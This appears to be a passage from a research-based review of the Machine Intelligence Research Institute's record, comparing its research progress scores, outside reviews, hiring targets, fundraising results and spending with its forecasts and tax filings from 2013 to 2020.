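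Answering questions on the forum in October 2016, Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems, which met his condition for remaining confident in the approach (MIRI, 2016). The benchmark was still far from being met in May 2019, when Bourgon wrote in MIRI's review of 2018 that nobody knew how to characterise good reasoning for agents embedded in their environment.

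### How the record can mislead

The new categories make the 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were. Soares underestimated Vingean reflection by 3 points that year, and overestimated error tolerance by 2 and value specification by 1. Robust delegation combines the three and is scored by the largest result, so it has a forecast of 3 and a score of 4, an error of 1 point where the separate errors add up to 6. MIRI warned readers about this in 2018 and printed the figures for the old categories as well. Bourgon's review of 2017, published later that year, has only the merged figures and does not repeat the warning.

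In that review, MIRI also misstated the 2016 forecast for embedded world-models as 3, although its earlier posts all give 5. This was probably accidental, since it makes an exact forecast look 2 points off.

The choice of year can change a score too. Garrabrant thought Sam Eisenstat's "untrollable prior", a result on logical uncertainty, deserved a 2. He counted it under 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, although the write-up appeared in 2018. If he had used the write-up's date, embedded world-models would have scored 2 for 2018 instead of 1. His choice was consistent with MIRI's practice of counting research it had not yet written up, and it made his own forecast look worse. He was not generous to his own work either. He co-wrote both the paper behind the subsystem alignment score and "Embedded Agency", the year's main publication on agent foundations, and gave each work's category a 2.

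A larger problem is that the scores left out anything MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and by 2018 it was keeping its research private by default. More of that year's work stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so his low scores may reflect slow research, a decision not to publish, or both. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. That was a sensible reason to stop rating public results, but MIRI did not replace the scores with a measure of its private work.

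### Outside judgements

In mid-2015 MIRI set a goal of getting public feedback from independent researchers on its agenda and early results. A year later Bourgon reported that an external review was under way. The review he described in his next annual post was Open Philanthropy's. MIRI therefore got the feedback it had asked for, but a possible funder organised it.

Four of the five pieces were papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each one. The advisers were Christiano, who had worked with MIRI; Steinhardt and Amodei, who had criticised its strategy in 2013; and Chris Olah. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside reviewers because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk,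 assessed it from a presentation.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an unsupervised, intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, led to transformative systems within 20 years.

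These verdicts nearly reverse MIRI's own ranking for 2015. MIRI gave itself a 5 for logical uncertainty that year, mainly for dividing the problem in two, but the reviewers were unimpressed by the papers that presented the two halves. The paper that impressed them most, on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself, belonged to Vingean reflection, where MIRI gave itself a 3. The detailed comments are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

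Soares had predicted much of this. His reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), includes the probabilities he had sent to Open Philanthropy before the reviews. They are better forecasts than the progress scores because he gave explicit probabilities and other people determined the results.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers: bad / "meh" / good | Overall reception |
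|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Unimpressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive |

Soares was wrong mainly about the last paper. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one outside reviewer found several problems in the online learning paper's proofs and could not confirm its results. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

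He agreed that neither of the papers on logical uncertainty was especially compelling on its own, but argued that they were valuable because the conflict between their two methods had led to logical induction. This is a reasonable defence of the 5, because MIRI was scoring progress on its own agenda while most reviewers were judging single papers. But the scores are of little use to outsiders, who have no reason to value that progress unless they already think the agenda is worthwhile. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but MIRI's high scores are also very hard for anyone else to confirm.

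The selection of papers may have hurt MIRI as well. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and this left out a paper on game theory that Soares thought had at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research later improved. A sceptic commenting on MIRI's fundraising post lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to the research.

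Dewey remained doubtful. He had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, and in 2017 he published a critique of the part known as highly reliable agent design, which covers logical uncertainty, naturalized induction, decision theory and Vingean reflection. He thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI. He knew of no case where a complete formal theory of this kind had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its faults, and few AI researchers had become strong supporters of the work. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback. Soares answered that basic theory, such as Bayesian probability, had helped AI before, and that a better understanding of reasoning should help prevent many kinds of failure at once.

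Dewey nevertheless wanted some of the work to continue, because hardly anyone else was doing it and he respected the people at MIRI who believed in it. He also observed that AI researchers were much more interested in value specification and corrigibility. Those topics belong to the two areas where MIRI's scores from 2015 to 2017 never rose above 2, so MIRI was reporting its greatest progress on problems that fewer outsiders thought important. Five years later, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described the approach as one of the most controversial in AI safety.

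In late 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety charities each year by weighing their published research against their budgets could no longer do so for MIRI. The reviewer had called the logical induction paper very impressive in 2016, but found that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018, while its estimated budget for 2019 was about $4.8 million. This assessment was somewhat harsh, since MIRI's review lists more than 20 public posts from 2018, though few formal papers. The reviewer accepted that safety might require secrecy, but pointed out that an organisation might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing worth publishing. Major donors could have read the private research and vouched for it to other donors, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

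## Checking the hiring, fundraising and spending targets

Outsiders can check MIRI's staff numbers and finances more easily than its research. MIRI published most of its hiring goals and budgets in advance, and as a US charity it reports its income and spending to the tax authorities every year. The news organisation ProPublica lists the main figures from those filings in its nonprofit database, on the page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

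### From one researcher to ten

At the end of 2013, four of MIRI's five full-time staff worked in operations, including Muehlhauser. In MIRI's review of that year's research, he defended this ratio by arguing that good operations staff are easier to find than good Friendly AI researchers, so MIRI should hire enough of them to let its researchers spend nearly all their time on research. He wrote that universities, by contrast, often load their best researchers with teaching, grant writing and administration.

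The ratio fell in April 2014, when Fallenstein and Soares joined as researchers. But Muehlhauser blamed that year's slow growth on a shortage of staff to run recruitment schemes, and he was still trying to hire more operations staff in March 2015. This supports his earlier view that MIRI could not have managed with fewer operations staff.

In 2015 the research team doubled from three to six. MIRI hired LaVictoire, Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant, while Soares moved from research to management. That summer, Soares (2015) told donors that $500,000 would let MIRI expand to ten core researchers "over the course of the year" and hire one or two type theorists. He wanted the type theorists, who work in a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying how an artificial reasoner can verify its own reasoning.

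Donors gave about $632,000, so money was not the obstacle to hiring. MIRI slowed its hiring in the first half of 2016 to train its recent hires. It had seven researchers that September and still had seven in March 2017, when it expected to reach ten within three or four months.

Bourgon did not return to this goal in his review of 2017. He named five new research staff but gave no total, and MIRI had already reported that, because of departures, its net additions were fewer than it had budgeted for. Later figures suggest a research team of about 11 at the end of 2017, but that number probably includes software engineers, who were not part of the original plan for "core" researchers. Even by this count, MIRI reached ten about a year later than Soares had suggested.

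MIRI never reported filling the type theorist post. In July 2016 Bourgon wrote that MIRI had advertised the job but would probably make its next few core hires first. An intern, Jack Gallagher, did some of the work in the meantime. In March 2017 Bourgon postponed the hire for at least another six months, and he did not mention the post in his next two reviews.

### Ten more by the end of 2019

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers needed for its new research directions. By November 2018, MIRI (2018) had added two and still considered ten "doable (though ambitious)". In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), Bourgon counted three hires and lowered his forecast to between six and eight, though he thought nine or ten was still possible.

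MIRI made eight hires, two short of its goal, and Bourgon's revised forecast was correct. He had made it with seven months left and only three hires made, so he evidently had a good idea of which candidates would join. A ninth recruit would bring the research team to 20 in February 2020, including one person on a six-month trial.

MIRI found many of its recruits through a new series of workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists. It held eight in 2018 and paid all participants' expenses. Programmers and computer scientists discussed AI risk, learned about the work of MIRI and other safety groups, and considered whether to join one of them. One of that year's participants joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other safety organisations. The research team grew by five during 2019, so it seems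 at most about half of the ten or so promising candidates had joined by the end of the year.

MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months. By the following May, it wanted to hire three of them and had made formal offers to two. Its summer fellows programme, run with the Center for Applied Rationality, attracted more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places in 2017. A smaller scheme paid skilled people to retrain for alignment work. MIRI made grants to two people, one of whom, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

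Counting hires can understate what workshops and fellows programmes achieve. MIRI's 2015 summer workshops and fellows programme led directly to only two job offers, but one went to Garrabrant, who developed logical induction the next year.

In December 2019, MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, its leaders had lost confidence in the research that most of the expansion was meant to support, and its 2020 update included neither a headcount nor any mention of the hiring goal.

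### What MIRI raised each year

The table shows the contributions MIRI reported in its reviews, counting donations and grants but not gifts in kind or investment gains. The last column shows the contributions from its tax filings.

| Year | MIRI's review | Tax filing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,237,557 | $1,237,556 |
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $1,584,114 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $2,277,661 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $5,846,451 |
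| 2018 | just over $5.1 million | $5,518,515 |

The two sources agree closely until 2018, when they differ by about $400,000. Bourgon warned only of small differences between MIRI's own records and its financial statements. His fundraising post that year left out money earmarked for AI Impacts, an independent research group that MIRI hosted. He may have done the same in the review, but he did not say so. As a result of the gap, Bourgon reported a 12 per cent fall in contributions from 2017, while the filings show a fall of about 6 per cent.

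The 2013 figures do not belong in the same table, because that year's review covered March to February. The income Muehlhauser listed in MIRI's fundraising review comes to about $1.57 million, excluding gifts in kind. For the 2013 calendar year, MIRI reported contributions of $1,329,419 to the tax authorities. Muehlhauser was evidently comparing calendar years when he wrote in the next review that MIRI had raised "slightly less" in 2014 than in 2013, since the totals in the two reviews show a drop of about a fifth.

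MIRI also moved to accrual accounting in 2014, which generally means recording income when a donor commits it, not when the cash arrives. Comparisons with 2012 and earlier are even less reliable, because MIRI then earned money from Singularity Summit tickets and some of its donors gave to support rationality training, which later moved to another organisation.

Corrections to the donor database matter much less. For example, the total for the summer 2015 fundraiser changed by only $54 between Soares's post and Bourgon's review.

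### Fundraising goals and results

Muehlhauser's fundraising goal for 2014 was $1.7 million. He called it a "stretch" goal from the start and warned of a substantial chance of missing it. MIRI raised 73 per cent of this in the calendar year, although the goal covered the twelve months from March. In MIRI's review, he explained that soon after setting the goal he had decided to focus on recruitment, and he still thought this was the right choice. But in MIRI's mid-2014 plan he had listed heavy fundraising among the top three goals, and recruitment also fell short.

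MIRI set two or more targets for each of its main fundraisers from 2015 to 2018 and explained what each target was meant to cover. In 2019 it set only one target.

| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5 million; $3 million; $6 million | $632,011 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000; $1 million; $1.25 million | $595,947 |
| December 2017 | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25 million | about $2.5 million |
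| Late 2018 | $500,000; $1.2 million | $951,817 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 |

MIRI planned to become a very different organisation if it reached its highest fundraising targets of 2015. At $6 million, Soares would have begun building a second research team to approach alignment from another angle. MIRI reached two of the targets, and the money funded more of the work it was already doing.

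In 2016 MIRI tried holding one fundraiser instead of two and fell about $154,000 short of its lowest target. Donors made up the difference by the end of the year. MIRI received about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when it had run winter fundraisers. MIRI concluded that the experiment had saved less work than it hoped, because staff still had to spend time fundraising at the end of the year.

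Bourgon also reported a "preliminary fulfillment" of a January 2016 goal of consistently taking in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. The qualifier mattered because MIRI would have raised only about $1.79 million in 2016 without a new $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy.

The 2017 fundraiser raised twice its highest target because cryptocurrency prices boomed. A year later, holders of cryptocurrency supplied only about 6 per cent of the money and matching donations made up about 37 per cent, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). Part of the matching money came from Facebook, which offered $7 million on one day in November to match donations to charities. The offer ran out in about 16 seconds, by which time eleven MIRI donors had secured about $40,000 of it.

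Without the matching donations, the 2018 fundraiser would have raised about $600,000, close to the results of 2015, 2016 and 2019. The comparison is rough, because MIRI received some matching money in other years too, but it suggests that MIRI could expect about $600,000 without a windfall and that the $1 million target for 2019 was too high.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes to US tax law and fewer matching offers. MIRI did not know how much each one mattered. Several donors had said they disagreed with its policy of keeping research private or could no longer judge its work. Chance was also a factor, because one to four large donors usually affected the total strongly, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.

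The shortfall had little immediate effect on MIRI's finances. Reaching $1 million would have left it with enough cash for 1.25 to 1.5 years, and it ended up with enough for 1.2 to 1.4.

### Dependence on a few donors

The largest gift of 2013 was about $525,000 in Ripple, a cryptocurrency, from Jed McCaleb, one of its developers. Muehlhauser wrote that it had let the research programme expand sooner than he had planned. In its review of 2017, MIRI put the gift at 33 per cent of 2013's contributions. That percentage matches the total contributions from March to February, but the gift would be about 40 per cent of the contributions in the calendar-year tax filing.

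Peter Thiel's foundation gave $250,000 in 2014, including its match for the winter fundraiser. This was a fifth of that year's contributions. Thiel stopped giving in 2015, but contributions still grew by 28 per cent, helped by $166,943 in grants from the Future of Life Institute and a single anonymous gift of $219,000. At least one of the large donors who replaced Thiel did not intend to give regularly.

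Cryptocurrency made up about 42 per cent of contributions in 2017. One anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, and Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, gave $764,970. MIRI acknowledged that the year was exceptional but pointed out that its other contributions, about $3.4 million, were still 1.5 times the total for 2016. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million of this. The remaining $2.1 million or so was about 20 per cent more than MIRI had raised in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant, so its ordinary support grew much more slowly than its total contributions.

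In 2018 the share of contributions from cryptocurrency fell to 23 per cent. An Ethereum investor's gift of $1.02 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.4 million together made up nearly half of the total contributions in MIRI's review. The number of donors fell by 16 per cent to 637, mainly because fewer people gave for the first time.

Open Philanthropy's share rose from about 22 per cent in 2016 to 27 per cent in 2018, despite its strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2020 it recommended a further grant of $7,703,750. MIRI counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, more than two-thirds of the support listed in MIRI's December update. Cryptocurrency also remained important. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists twelve donors who have given at least $500,000, and five of them are Ethereum investors or people who developed a cryptocurrency.

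### Budgets and spending

MIRI spent slightly less than planned while it struggled to hire, and much more than planned once it had a large surplus. The estimates below are the last ones MIRI published before or early in each year.

| Year | Estimate | MIRI's later figure | Tax filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83 million | $1.73 million | $1.76 million |
| 2017 | $2.25 million | just under $2.1 million | $2.12 million |
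| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly above $7.4 million | $7.72 million |

Bourgon rightly considered the 2017 projections "fairly accurate", but MIRI had not achieved everything the budget was meant to fund. The largest saving came from the departure of the researchers on the machine learning agenda.

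In 2018 MIRI spent about a third more than it had projected. Bourgon attributed this to donors giving much more than expected and MIRI finding useful ways to spend it. Internships accounted for about $170,000 of the overspend and retraining grants for $54,000. About $300,000 more went on a new office in Berkeley. The landlord wanted a tenant from November, two months before MIRI could move, and the open layout had to be rebuilt so researchers had somewhere quiet to work. Together these items account for a little over half of the overspend. Most of the rest went on the workshops, higher salaries and legal fees for staff visas, for which Bourgon gave no separate figures.

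The explanation is plausible, and MIRI could afford the extra spending. It is less clear why its estimates were still too low near the end of the year. In December 2017 MIRI expected to spend about $1.9 million that year but spent $2.1 million. In late November 2018 it expected to spend $3.5 million that year, about $250,000 less than the final figure.

The tax filing for 2018 broadly confirms the review. MIRI reported expenses of $3,660,550, about $90,000 less than Bourgon's figure. He had warned that his figure would be higher, because he counted the whole cost of the renovation in 2018 while the formal accounts would spread it over several years. MIRI has published an independent auditor's report for every year since 2016. For 2012 to 2015 it published accountants' reviews, which involve less checking than an audit.

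In 2019, MIRI spent more than $5.5 million, the top of its estimated range. The range excluded one-off costs such as moving offices, so the comparison is a little unfair, but MIRI did not explain how much of the excess came from those costs. It also spent about $1.3 million more than it took in that year, its first deficit since 2011.

In December 2017, MIRI estimated that if it met its goal of hiring about ten people, it would spend $6.3 million over the next two years. It added eight and spent about $9.7 million. Some of the difference paid for the office, raises for existing staff and workshops that also benefited other organisations. Some went to salaries for experienced programmers, whom MIRI had said it would pay whatever they needed. In 2019 it paid one of them, Edward Kmett, $428,513, nearly three times what it paid Yudkowsky.
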